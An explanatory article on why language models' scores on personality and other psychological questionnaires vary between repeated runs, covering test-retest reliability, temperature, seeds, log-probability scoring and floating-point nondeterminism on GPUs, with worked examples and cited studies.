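# Run-to-run variability and test-retest reliability of language-model questionnaire answers

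## What does it mean to give a language model the same questionnaire twice?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, is a computer program trained on a large amount of text to predict what text comes next. Since about 2022, researchers have been giving these models questionnaires that psychologists wrote to measure people's personality, values, moral judgement and political opinions. The model returns a number for how much it agrees with each statement, and the researchers score its answers as they would a person's. When they give the same model the same questionnaire again, the scores often differ.

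Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2024), in *Personality testing of large language models*, gave seven models the same tests on two occasions, five days apart. One test was the Big Five Inventory-2, which uses 60 statements to measure five broad personality traits, including Extraversion (roughly, sociability and energy). Google's Gemini averaged 2.75 for Extraversion on a scale from 1 to 5, with a standard deviation of 0.24 over the two occasions, which implies scores of about 2.58 and 2.92. The average person in the human comparison data scores 3.23, with a standard deviation of 0.80. Gemini therefore scored about 0.8 standard deviations below the average person on one occasion and only 0.4 below on the other.

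Later models vary too. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a 44-item Big Five test 20 times and found a standard deviation of 0.37 for Extraversion. At that spread, scores from two runs would differ by about 0.4 points on average.

### From answers to a score

An inventory is a fixed set of questionnaire items whose answers combine into one or more scores. An item is a single statement or question, usually with a numbered agreement scale. Four of the Extraversion items given to human participants in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) illustrate the scoring. Answers range from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree), with 3 as neutral. The answers in the table are invented.

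| Item | Run 1: answer | Run 1: points | Run 2: answer | Run 2: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Am the life of the party | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Don't talk a lot (reverse-worded) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Start conversations | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Keep in the background (reverse-worded) | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Scale score (mean) | | 2.75 | | 3.25 |

Agreeing with "Don't talk a lot" indicates lower Extraversion, so the scorer flips the answer by subtracting it from 6. Test writers include such reverse-worded items partly to guard against respondents who agree with everything. The scale score is the mean (in some inventories the sum) of the answers to one trait's items after flipping. A run is one complete administration of the inventory.

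Here, two answers changed by one point each, and the scale score changed by half a point. Each answer has less effect on the score of a longer scale. The Big Five Inventory-2 has twelve Extraversion items, so a one-point change in one answer shifts the score by only 0.08. Gemini's gap equals a net change of four points across the twelve items.

A scale score reflects only the net change in answers, so individual changes can cancel out. If a third run gave 3, 3, 3 and 4 to the four items above, the score would be 2.75 again, although two answers differ from the first run. Bodroža and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 2.33 for negative emotionality on both occasions, even though its item-by-item agreement was worse than chance. A repeated scale score is therefore weaker evidence that the answers were repeated than it looks.

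### What psychologists mean by test-retest reliability

Human scores wobble as well, and psychologists have a standard way to handle it. They treat an observed score $X$ as a true score $T$ plus an error $E$:

$$X = T + E$$

The true score is less grand than its name. It is the average that a person would get over endlessly many independent repeats of the test, if anyone could arrange them. The error is whatever pushed one particular sitting above or below that average, such as mood, tiredness or a misread statement. If errors are unrelated to true scores, the two variances add up, and reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores:

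$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T) + \mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

Nobody can observe $T$ directly, so psychologists test the same people twice with the same items and correlate the two sets of scores. This correlation, called test-retest reliability, equals the ratio above if true scores do not change between the two tests and the errors on the two occasions are independent and have equal variance.

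In *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100*, Henry, Thielmann and colleagues (2022) gave 416 people a 100-item inventory of six traits twice, about 13 days apart. The median correlation between sittings was .88 for the six trait scores and .65 for single items. Trait scores do better because errors on different items partly cancel. The interval is a compromise, because people may remember and copy their answers if they retake a test too soon, but may really have changed if they retake it after a year.

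A score with a very low test-retest correlation is close to useless. *Designing and evaluating tasks to measure individual differences in experimental psychology*, a tutorial for researchers, gives the example of a supposedly stable trait whose scores correlate at only 0.1 over one week. Relating such a score to anything else is pointless because it does not measure a lasting difference between the people who took the test.

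Reliability also depends on how much the respondents differ from one another. Suppose a test's error has a standard deviation of 0.3. Among people whose observed scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, its reliability is (0.64 − 0.09) / 0.64, or .86. Among more similar people, with a standard deviation of 0.4, the same error gives a reliability of .44. A single model is the extreme case, with no spread between respondents at all. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) therefore keeps the two-occasion correlation for its human group and has each model complete the questionnaire many times independently. The natural summary of these repeated scores is the run-to-run standard deviation (run-to-run SD), the spread of the score over repeated runs with the same prompt, settings and model version. A small run-to-run SD does not guarantee a high reliability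 coefficient.

Internal consistency is a separate property that is also often called "reliability". It is the degree to which the items of one scale agree, so that respondents who score high on one item tend to score high on the rest. Researchers usually report it as a coefficient called alpha, which needs only one sitting. In humans, a scale can have low internal consistency and still produce stable scores over time. In Henry and colleagues' data, the four unconventionality items had an alpha of just .54, yet people's scores on them correlated at .78 across the two weeks. The items covered rather different things, but people answered each fairly steadily.

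The gap can be much wider with a model. A model that answers 4 to every item scores 3.0 on the four statements above in every run, with a run-to-run SD of zero, even though it has agreed both that it starts conversations and that it keeps in the background. The opposite failure is also possible. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns that very high internal consistency may mean that the model is producing a coherent story across the items instead of responding to each one independently. High consistency within one run doesn't show whether the next run will produce the same story.

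### How a model produces an answer

A model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. As Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, set it out, the model computes a probability for every possible next token from two inputs:

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = f(x_{<t};\, \theta)$$

Here $x_t$ is the next token, $\theta$ stands for the numbers the model learned in training, and $x_{<t}$ is the context, which is all the text before that token. For a questionnaire item, the context usually contains the instructions, the statement, the answer scale and anything earlier in the conversation.

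This calculation gives a probability for each possible next token, and the software then draws one token according to those probabilities. If the model gives the answer "3" a probability of 60%, "4" 30% and "2" 10%, two separate draws will differ 54% of the time. When a model writes out some reasoning before it answers, the software draws each token of that reasoning in the same way, so the reasoning in two runs may already differ before either reaches an answer.

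Two settings, temperature and seed, control the draw. The lower the temperature, the more the draw favours the most likely answer, and at zero the software is meant to simply take the most likely token. The seed is the number that starts the random-number generator behind the draw, so in principle the same seed reproduces the same sequence of draws.

Researchers cannot always control a model's settings. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) requested a temperature of 0.5 for all ten models it studied, but two OpenAI reasoning models accept only 1.0, and the developer of a third model, Kimi K2.5, lists its temperature as fixed. The intermediary service relaying the requests did not report which temperature was used. "Same settings" can therefore mean that the researchers sent the same request but could not confirm which settings the provider applied.

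### Fresh conversations

Ordinary use does not change $\theta$, so an earlier run of the questionnaire can influence a later one only if text from it is in the context. Researchers use a fresh conversation when they start a run, or a single item, with no earlier turns in the context.

The main exception is a memory feature. Some chat services store notes from past conversations and insert them into new ones, which puts the earlier run back into the context. *When conviction outpaces evidence* (2026) tested three chatbots on self-assessment of attention deficit disorder, with memory turned off and a new chat for every evaluation. Lin recommends running reliability tests through the provider's programming interface (API) instead of a chat website. In the API, researchers can usually choose the exact model version and the settings.

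The two-week wait between tests gives people time to forget their earlier answers. A model in a fresh conversation has no access to its earlier answers, so a second run after one minute is as independent of the first as a run after two weeks. Waiting longer mainly increases the chance that the provider will change something between runs.

Studies define a run differently, however. Sakai and colleagues presented their 44 items in sequence and repeated any question that did not get a valid number. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) sent each of 157 items as a separate request with no history, so one run consists of 157 fresh conversations. They resubmitted an item up to four times if the model refused or gave an unusable reply, then averaged the valid answers for each scale. About 13% of items still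 had no valid answer. With this design, two scores may differ partly because different items dropped out, and readers could not see this from a table of scale scores.

### What can differ between two runs

If the wording and the answer format stay the same, four things can still change the answers:

- Chance picks the tokens, so identical probabilities can yield different numbers.
- The serving system's arithmetic is slightly inexact. Computers round their intermediate results, and the rounding can vary between two identical requests, which may tip an answer when two options are nearly tied.
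- The preceding text may differ. Earlier items and answers count, and so do stored memories, custom instructions and the system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that come before the conversation.
- The provider may have changed the model version, sometimes without announcing it. Lin regards these silent updates as the greatest threat to reproducibility when researchers set the temperature to zero.

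Only the first two affect the answers when someone sends identical requests to an unchanged model in fresh conversations, and the run-to-run SD should capture their combined effect. The other two change the input or the model. In practice the two pairs are easy to mix up. Bodroža and colleagues state that no updates took place between their two occasions, but they tested Gemini through Google's own app, where an outsider can hardly verify that, so chance may not explain the whole Extraversion gap.

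Software can also create false agreement. Some research setups store a model's reply and return it whenever an identical request arrives. Ten runs would match because the model answered only once. Lin advises turning this storage off or adding a unique identifier to each prompt.

When researchers paraphrase the instructions, reverse the order of the options or relabel them from letters to numbers, they are testing what psychologists call parallel-forms reliability, which is whether the score stays the same when the form of the questionnaire changes. This differs from test-retest reliability because a model might give the same answer all 100 times to one wording and a different answer all 100 times to another.

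Some designs mix the two. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) crosses three system prompts with three temperatures and three seeds, giving 27 conditions for each model and task. This is a sensible way to produce varied responses, but the spread across all 27 is not a run-to-run SD, because the system prompt changes the request's wording and the temperature changes the odds of each answer, whereas the seed changes neither. Shao and colleagues had a related problem when they collected answers to one prompt in April 2026 and to a second in June. They caution that the differences may partly reflect changes to the deployed models.

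### Why single runs are a problem

Many published claims about what a model is like, including personality profiles, rest on one run or very few. Bodroža and colleagues say the stability of models' answers over time has rarely been studied, and they cite an early study that compared three models with human norms but tested the models on a single occasion. In related work, *Conditional validity in LLM-mediated L2 assessment* (2026) reviewed about 52 studies that used models in second-language assessment and found that only five had submitted identical inputs repeatedly and 14 did not state the model version.

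Repeating a questionnaire may be unnecessary for some purposes. *The Ethics Engine* (2025), which describes a software tool for giving models questionnaires, reports that ten runs produced nearly identical answers, with standard deviations often below 0.1 on seven-point scales, and concludes that extensive repetition is unnecessary for establishing patterns. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns shared by 50 models across 45 questionnaires. They deliberately kept random sampling on, reasoning that independent noise would tend to hide such patterns, so any they found would be a conservative result. This reasoning seems right for correlations across many models, but it gives much less support to a claim about where one particular model stands.

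A single run of each model is more likely to rank two models correctly when their average scores are further apart. In the results of Sakai and colleagues, GPT-4o averaged 3.15 for Extraversion and GPT-5 averaged 3.10, with run-to-run SDs of 0.28 and 0.37. If scores roughly follow a bell curve across runs, a researcher who ran each model once would find GPT-5 more extraverted about 46% of the time. For Conscientiousness, where the averages were 4.12 and 4.69 and the SDs 0.32 and 0.16, a single run of each would put the models in the wrong order only about 6% of the time.

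## How do temperature and seed change a score?

A run-to-run SD describes a model at one temperature. At another temperature, the same model will usually have a different SD and often a different average score. If the model answers with a single token, a simple calculation from its answer probabilities gives the exact size of both changes.

### One item at four temperatures

Before a model has probabilities, it has a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The standard formula for turning logits into probabilities is the softmax. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on randomness in AI systems, write it with the temperature $T$ included:

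$$p_T(k) = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$, and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the answers 3, 4 and 5 have logits of 0, 1.79 and 1.10, and all other tokens have negligible probability. At $T = 1$ the three exponentials are 1, 6 and 3, which gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. Halving the temperature doubles each exponent, which squares the exponentials to 1, 36 and 9. The probabilities become 0.02, 0.78 and 0.20.

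| Temperature | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Mean answer | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 4.17 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 4.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 4.14 | 0.71 |

At $T = 0$ the formula would divide by zero, so software usually takes the most probable token instead, as Hydari and Iqbal explain. This is called greedy decoding.

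Lowering the temperature shrinks the SD, but it also changes the mean. At $T = 1$ the expected score (the probability-weighted average of the answers) is 4.20. At $T = 0$ the model answers 4 every time, because 4 is the most likely answer. A researcher who sets the temperature to zero to remove noise therefore measures the most likely answer instead of the expected score.

For this item, the expected score and the score at temperature zero are only 0.2 apart, but the gap can be much larger. If a model puts 55% on "4" and 45% on "2", its expected score is 3.1 and its score at zero is 4. A small change in wording that swapped those probabilities would lower the expected score by 0.2 and the score at zero by 2 points. Setting the temperature to zero can also hide a real difference between models. A second model with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 on the answers 3, 4 and 5 would have an expected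 score of 3.80, but at zero it would score 4, the same as the first model.

A more practical problem is that the model stops giving usable answers at high temperatures. Suppose 100,000 irrelevant tokens each have a probability of one in a billion at $T = 1$, for a total of 0.01% of replies. At $T = 2$ they would account for about two-thirds. Repeating the request until a number comes back leaves the relative odds of the valid answers unchanged, so the table still applies, but most requests produce no usable answer.

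The top-p setting can also shift the mean. It limits the draw to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities total at least $p$. With $T = 1$ and top-p at 0.8, the software would drop the answer 3 from the worked item and rescale the other two to 0.67 and 0.33. The mean would rise to 4.33 and the SD would fall to 0.47. A paper that reports its temperature but not its top-p has not fully described how it sampled answers.

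### From one item to a scale score

Averaging over items reduces the noise, but how far depends on whether the answers within a run move together. For $n$ items that each have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ over runs, and an average correlation of $\rho$ with one another, the variance of the scale score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{scale score}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr]$$

If the model answers ten items like the one in the table independently at $T = 1$, the run-to-run SD of the scale score is $0.60/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.19. If the answers correlate at 0.3, the SD is 0.37, almost twice as large. Adding items reduces the SD much less when the answers are correlated. With forty items, it would be 0.09 for independent answers and 0.34 for correlated ones, and no number of items could bring the SD for correlated answers below 0.33.

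Draws are normally independent when each item is sent in a fresh conversation. When all the items are asked in one call, later answers depend on earlier ones, because the software adds each token it draws to the context the model uses to compute the next probabilities. Suppose a model draws a 5 for "Am the life of the party". A high answer to "Start conversations" then becomes more likely, because human-written text tends to continue such a self-description consistently. In another run the first draw might be a 3, and the later answers would then tend to be lower too.

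Reverse-worded items complicate this. If the model plays a consistent character, it will agree with "Start conversations" and disagree with "Don't talk a lot", so the answers correlate positively after reverse-scoring and the SD remains 0.37. If it instead tends to repeat its last number, reverse-scoring turns half of those repetitions into opposites. On a scale with five forward and five reverse-worded items, a correlation of 0.3 between the raw answers would then lower the SD to 0.16, slightly below the figure for independent answers. A small run-to-run SD from a one-call design can therefore come from the model repeating numbers regardless of what the items say.

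The same formula gives a rough check on published figures. Sakai and colleagues, who asked their items in sequence, found a run-to-run SD of 0.37 for GPT-5's Extraversion score. If eight of their 44 items measured Extraversion, as in the standard 44-item Big Five Inventory, and the answers were independent, each answer would need an SD of about 1.05 to produce that figure. An item answered 3 half the time and 5 the other half has roughly that SD. Either GPT-5's individual answers varied that much, or its answers within a run rose and fell together. The second seems more likely, but the scale scores alone are not enough to tell.

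### What a seed fixes

To draw a token, the software divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as that token's probability. It then generates a number in the interval and picks the token whose segment contains it. For the worked item at $T = 1$, a number below 0.1 gives the answer 3, one between 0.1 and 0.7 gives 4, and a higher one gives 5. A deterministic algorithm that imitates randomness generates the numbers, so the same seed can reproduce them in the same order.

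According to Hydari and Iqbal, the same random numbers produce the same answers only if the model, context, sampling code, numerical results and position in the random-number sequence also match. Their script loads two copies of GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI, and gives both the same seed, so both should write the same text even with sampling on. Changing the temperature can change the answer even when the random number stays the same, because it moves the boundaries on the ruler. With a random number of 0.75, the worked item gets a 5 at $T = 1$ and a 4 at $T = 0.5$.

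Fixing the seed does not make a score more accurate. Running the ten-item scale with seed 42 gives one draw from a distribution with a mean of 4.20 and an SD of 0.19, and another researcher who uses seed 42 under matching conditions will get the same draw. About 43% of seeds would give a score at least 0.2 away from the mean, and a single run can't show whether 42 is one of them. If a hundred laboratories reproduced the result with that seed, they would still have a sample of one. Running twenty seeds and publishing the list makes the result reproducible and also gives an estimate of the mean and spread.

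A fixed seed can bring back the correlation that fresh conversations are supposed to remove. Suppose a researcher sends ten items as separate requests with the same seed, and the answer is the first token of each reply. With the simple method above, every item gets the same random number. If that number is 0.95, all ten answers come from the top of their distributions. Ten copies of the worked item would get identical answers, and the SD of the scale score across seeds would be 0.60 instead of 0.19. Giving each item its own seed avoids this.

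### Reading the expected score from token probabilities

Some providers return the probabilities of the likeliest tokens along with the reply, usually as logarithms (log-probabilities). Where they do, a researcher can calculate the expected score without repeating the item. For an item with answers from 1 to $K$, the calculation weights each answer by its probability:

$$s = \frac{1\,p_1 + 2\,p_2 + \dots + K\,p_K}{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_K}, \qquad p_k = e^{\ell_k}$$

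Here $\ell_k$ is the log-probability of answer $k$, and $p_k$ is its probability. The denominator rescales the valid answers' probabilities to add up to one, which removes any probability that belonged to other tokens. The expected score for the worked item is $3 \times 0.1 + 4 \times 0.6 + 5 \times 0.3 = 4.20$. The same probabilities also give the item's SD, so a researcher who asks each item in a fresh conversation can predict the run-to-run SD of the whole scale from one request per item. With thirty ordinary runs, this item's mean would still have a standard error of 0.11.

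*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared scores averaged over repeated runs with scores weighted by the probability of each answer. Contreras gave 25 models 300 items about chatbot behaviour, such as whether the model adds more background than the user asked for. Each model answered every item 30 times in fresh conversations, with temperature and top-p at 1. For the seven models that returned log-probabilities, the two kinds of score correlated at .999 on average.

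This is strong evidence that the mean over repeated runs approaches the expected score. A correlation could miss a constant gap between the two sets of scores, but there is no obvious reason for such a gap, because both methods estimate the same average when the settings leave the probabilities unmodified. At $T = 0.5$, the run averages would have converged to slightly different values. The bigger limitation is that the other 18 models, including all six from Anthropic and Google, returned no log-probabilities in this study, so repeated runs were the only method available for every model.

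When all the items share one call, the probabilities for the tenth item depend on the nine answers the model has already sampled. The expected answer calculated from those probabilities would therefore be different in a run with different earlier answers.

### When the model reasons before it answers

Many current models reason before they give the final number, often out of the user's sight. Since that reasoning is sampled too, the overall probability of an answer is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written:

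$$P(\text{answer} = k) = \sum_{r} P(r)\, P(k \mid r)$$

where $r$ stands for one complete reasoning text. The final token can look almost certain in every run even though the answer varies widely between runs. Take "Start conversations". In 70% of runs, suppose, the reasoning settles on the thought that a chatbot is friendly and talkative, and the model then gives the answer 4 with 99% probability. In the other 30%, the reasoning settles on the thought that a chatbot only ever replies to people, and the answer is 2 with 99% probability. If the last 1% goes to the answer 3 in both cases, the expected score is 3.40 and the SD is 0.91. A researcher who read the probabilities at the end of a single run would get an expected score of 3.99 or 2.01 and an SD of only 0.10.

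The variance formula shows where the rest of the spread went:

$$\mathrm{Var}(A) = \mathrm{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(A \mid r)\bigr] + \mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathrm{E}[A \mid r]\bigr)$$

The first term is the uncertainty left after the reasoning is finished, and the final token's probabilities reflect only this uncertainty. The second term is the variation between different samples of reasoning, which makes up 99% of the total in this example. Estimating the second term requires repeated runs, each with newly sampled reasoning.

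Two of Contreras's seven models, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, reason before answering. The average correlation across all seven was .999, so neither model's correlation could have been much lower. Perhaps the reasoning rarely changed the answer to such short questions. But the agreement would also be this high if the probabilities were averages over many runs, so it is not a reason to trust the final token of one run.

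Reasoning also affects the score at a temperature of zero, which may then be neither the expected score nor the most common one. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, and these tokens need not lead to the most likely answer. Suppose the first word of the reasoning is "I" with probability 0.40, "As" with 0.35 and "This" with 0.25, and that "I" always leads to the answer 2 while the other two always lead to 4. The model then answers 4 in 60% of runs at $T = 1$, but always answers 2 at $T = 0$ because it always starts with "I".

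### What happens to real scores

Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, gave the 60-item Big Five Inventory-2 to six fairly small open models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. They tested each model at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. The prompt asked the model to respond as if it were a human taking a personality test and to reply only with a number. Two traits shifted with temperature in the pooled scores of the six models.

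| Trait | Correlation with temperature | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | −.59 | 35% |
| Extraversion | +.50 | 25% |
| Agreeableness | −.19 | 3% |
| Conscientiousness | +.16 | 3% |
| Openness | +.02 | under 1% |

Neuroticism scores were lower and extraversion scores higher at higher temperatures. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou relate this to findings that creative people tend to be more extraverted and less neurotic, but stress that temperature is not a psychological trait. The softmax alone could produce such shifts. Raising the temperature can move an item's mean up or down, depending on the initial answer probabilities, and the items of one trait may well shift in the same direction.

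The evidence for these trends is moderate at best. Each model took the test only once at each temperature, so the design can't show how the run-to-run SD grows with temperature. The noise from single runs is more likely to blur a trend than to create one. The reported significance levels suggest that the analysis used one pooled score per temperature. With 21 such points, a correlation of .50 has a p-value of about .02, which would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing five traits, although the Neuroticism result would. Pooling may also hide models that moved in opposite directions, a possibility Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou raise. They also note that responses looked fairly stable up to a temperature of about 0.5 and less stable above it.

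An older experiment with GPT-4 found smaller effects. In *LLMs Simulate Big Five Personality Traits* (2024), GPT-4's mean Extraversion rose from 3.68 to 3.80 to 3.85 as the temperature went from 1 to 1.5 to 2. Under a second version of the prompt, the means were 3.80, 3.74 and 3.81, with no upward trend. The standard deviations were mostly between 0.05 and 0.13 and did not grow consistently with temperature. Very lopsided answer probabilities would explain these small effects, because temperature matters most for items on which several answers have substantial probability. An answer with a probability of 99.9% at $T = 1$ still has about 97% at $T = 2$ if one other answer has the remaining probability.

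The best measurement of how much noise temperature adds comes from essay grading. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Brazilian exam essays from 0 to 1,000, three times each at a temperature of 0.7. Eleven of the models also scored a subset of 125 essays three times at a temperature of zero. Sunkavalli attributed 38% to 100% of the variance between repeated scores to the chosen temperature, depending on the model. For the mid-priced and expensive models, the range was 44% to 61%. At zero, one model gave identical scores every time, while others still varied because of the serving system.

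Those percentages refer to variance. Removing 38% of the variance lowers the SD by only about 21%, and removing 61% lowers it by about 38%. Even so, any reliability figure for these graders depends heavily on the temperature setting, so Sunkavalli limits the study's consistency estimates to a temperature of 0.7.

No model's mean grade changed by more than 9 points out of 1,000 between the two temperatures. This is consistent with the arithmetic of the worked item, because the most likely grade will be above the expected grade for some essays and below it for others, and over 125 essays the differences can largely cancel. A personality scale has perhaps a dozen items, all about one trait, so there is less reason to expect the differences to cancel. Still, the essay result suggests that large shifts in the mean are not inevitable.

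### Which current models still accept these settings

Much of this advice requires control over the temperature, which researchers no longer have on several leading commercial models. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, requests must omit the temperature, top-p and log-probability settings unless reasoning is switched off completely. Researchers can do this on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but they are then testing the model without its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not allow reasoning to be switched off, so researchers cannot set their temperature at all.

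Anthropic's recent models are at least as restrictive. *Claude Fable 5*, a specification page from Amazon's cloud service, AWS, lists 1.0 as the only permitted temperature, and the model's reasoning is always on. According to the documentation of LiteLLM, a software library for sending requests to many providers, requests to Claude Fable 5.1 with any non-default temperature return an error.

OpenRouter is a service that relays requests to many companies' models. Its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that Claude 5 Sonnet no longer supports temperature and that the service ignores the setting if a request includes it. Without an error to alert them, researchers who requested a temperature of zero from a dozen models through such a service could report "temperature 0" for all of them in good faith, although some were sampling normally. Those models would then look less stable than the rest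 because the service had ignored the setting.

Seed settings are also becoming less available. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its programming interfaces, marks the seed setting as deprecated, which usually means that the company discourages its use and may remove it. Even with a seed, OpenAI only tried to return identical results and did not guarantee them. Sunkavalli's essay graders ran on Amazon's Bedrock platform through an interface with no seed setting, so the study saved every reply word for word as its permanent record.

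Researchers who run open models on their own computers can still set the temperature and the seed and read the token probabilities. With GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5, they have to use the provider's sampling settings and estimate the expected score by running the questionnaire many times.

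## Why do answers differ even at temperature zero?

Identical requests often get different answers even at a temperature of zero, although no token is drawn at random. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reports giving an open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and getting 80 different texts. The first 102 tokens were the same every time. From the 103rd, 992 texts gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

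The differences arise while the computer is calculating the logits, before it chooses any token.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Each logit is the result of many long sums. Computers store numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so almost every addition requires rounding. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that can represent only multiples of 1/128 between 1 and 2.

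Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1:

- Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043. BF16 rounds this up to 1.0078.
- Adding 0.0016 to 1 gives 1.0016, which BF16 rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which it also rounds down to 1.

The same three numbers add up to 1.0078 or 1, depending on the order in which they are added. In FP32, a 32-bit format with steps about 65,000 times finer, both orders give the same result in this example.

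### Why the order depends on other people's requests

A provider's server processes many users' requests together in a batch on graphics processors (GPUs), which have many cores working in parallel. A large batch contains enough work for each core to do whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and then combines their partial results. For example, a sum of 100 numbers might become five sums of 20. Splitting changes the order of addition, which can change the last digits of the result. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which users can neither see nor control.

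Thinking Machines Lab disputes the popular explanation that the cores finish in an unpredictable order and the GPU adds up their results as they arrive. Yuan and colleagues give a version of this explanation, attributing the varying order to the scheduling of parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab argues that the calculations that generate text normally don't add results in order of arrival. When the company repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results matched to the last bit. A server that received exactly the same set of requests twice would give identical answers. The best evidence for the batch explanation is that all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical once the company made the order of addition independent of the batch size.

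Commercial services have other sources of variation too. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that successive requests may go to different GPUs. They repeatedly sent OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the prompt "x" and found that the log-probabilities for the first token of the reply fluctuated around an average over two weeks.

### The fix and its cost

Software is batch-invariant if the result for one request does not depend on what else is in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab achieved this by rewriting the three operations that involve long sums: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention (the step in which the model combines information from earlier tokens). To keep the GPU busy, standard software may divide an attention sum over 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250 at one time and a different number of pieces at another. The new version always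 uses pieces of 256, so 1,000 tokens become three pieces of 256 and one of 232 however busy the server is.

Computing in a fixed order is slower. To generate 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens from a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds, the first batch-invariant version took 55, and an improved version took 42, about 60% longer than the standard. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open-source program for running models, adopted the method. Researchers with their own hardware can use it, but customers of a commercial service can use it only if the provider has installed it.

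Another option is to calculate in FP32, which makes the rounding errors so small that they rarely matter, even though the order of addition can still vary. According to Yuan and colleagues, FP32 doubles both memory use and running time compared with BF16.

### How much the output changes

Yuan and colleagues ran four open models with greedy decoding on twelve set-ups that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The table shows how much the results varied across set-ups on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The first two models reason at length before answering.

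| Model | SD of accuracy, BF16 (points) | SD of accuracy, FP32 (points) | SD of reply length, BF16 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 0 | 119 |

Each problem counts for 3.3 points, so an SD of 9.2 points equals nearly three problems. On a larger set of 500 problems, the first model's replies diverged for over 90% of the problems in BF16 and for 2.2% in FP32. Its accuracy on that set had an SD of only about one point in BF16, so most of the diverging replies probably still reached the same answer.

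These figures may overstate what a user of one service would see, because both the GPUs and the batch size changed. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) changed only the batch size for three small open models. In BF16, the first generated token changed for 2.1% of inputs, and by the twentieth token 25% of the replies differed. In FP32, no token changed.

It is unclear whether answers vary more in busy or quiet periods. Yuan and colleagues found more variation with small batches, whereas *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026), a study of token probabilities, found more with large ones. There is no good reason yet to run questionnaires at a particular time of day.

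### Which questionnaire items are at risk

Fu and colleagues ran four open models 50 times on the same questions, batched with other questions, and recorded the probabilities of the most likely tokens. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. This held for every model and for all four types of GPU they tried.

The logits themselves varied by similar amounts everywhere, so the difference comes from the softmax. If only two answers have a real chance and one of them has probability $p$, a small change $\delta$ in the gap between their logits changes $p$ by about

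$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\delta$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the two answers are tied and 0.01 when one has 99%. Suppose a model is choosing between 3 and 4 on two items, and rounding lowers the logit of "4" by 0.08 relative to that of "3" on both:

| Item | P(4) before | P(4) after | Answer at T = 0 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near tie | 0.51 | 0.49 | 4, then 3 | 3.51, then 3.49 |
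| Clear preference | 0.99 | 0.989 | 4 both times | 3.99 both times |

On the near-tied item, a shift of 0.02 in probability moves the answer by a whole scale point. Yuan and colleagues show a shift of about this size. In one run, the word "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, and in another it trailed by a hundredth of a percentage point. The gap between the logits had changed by about 0.12. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so if the logits are in that range, one rounding step is enough to cause the change.

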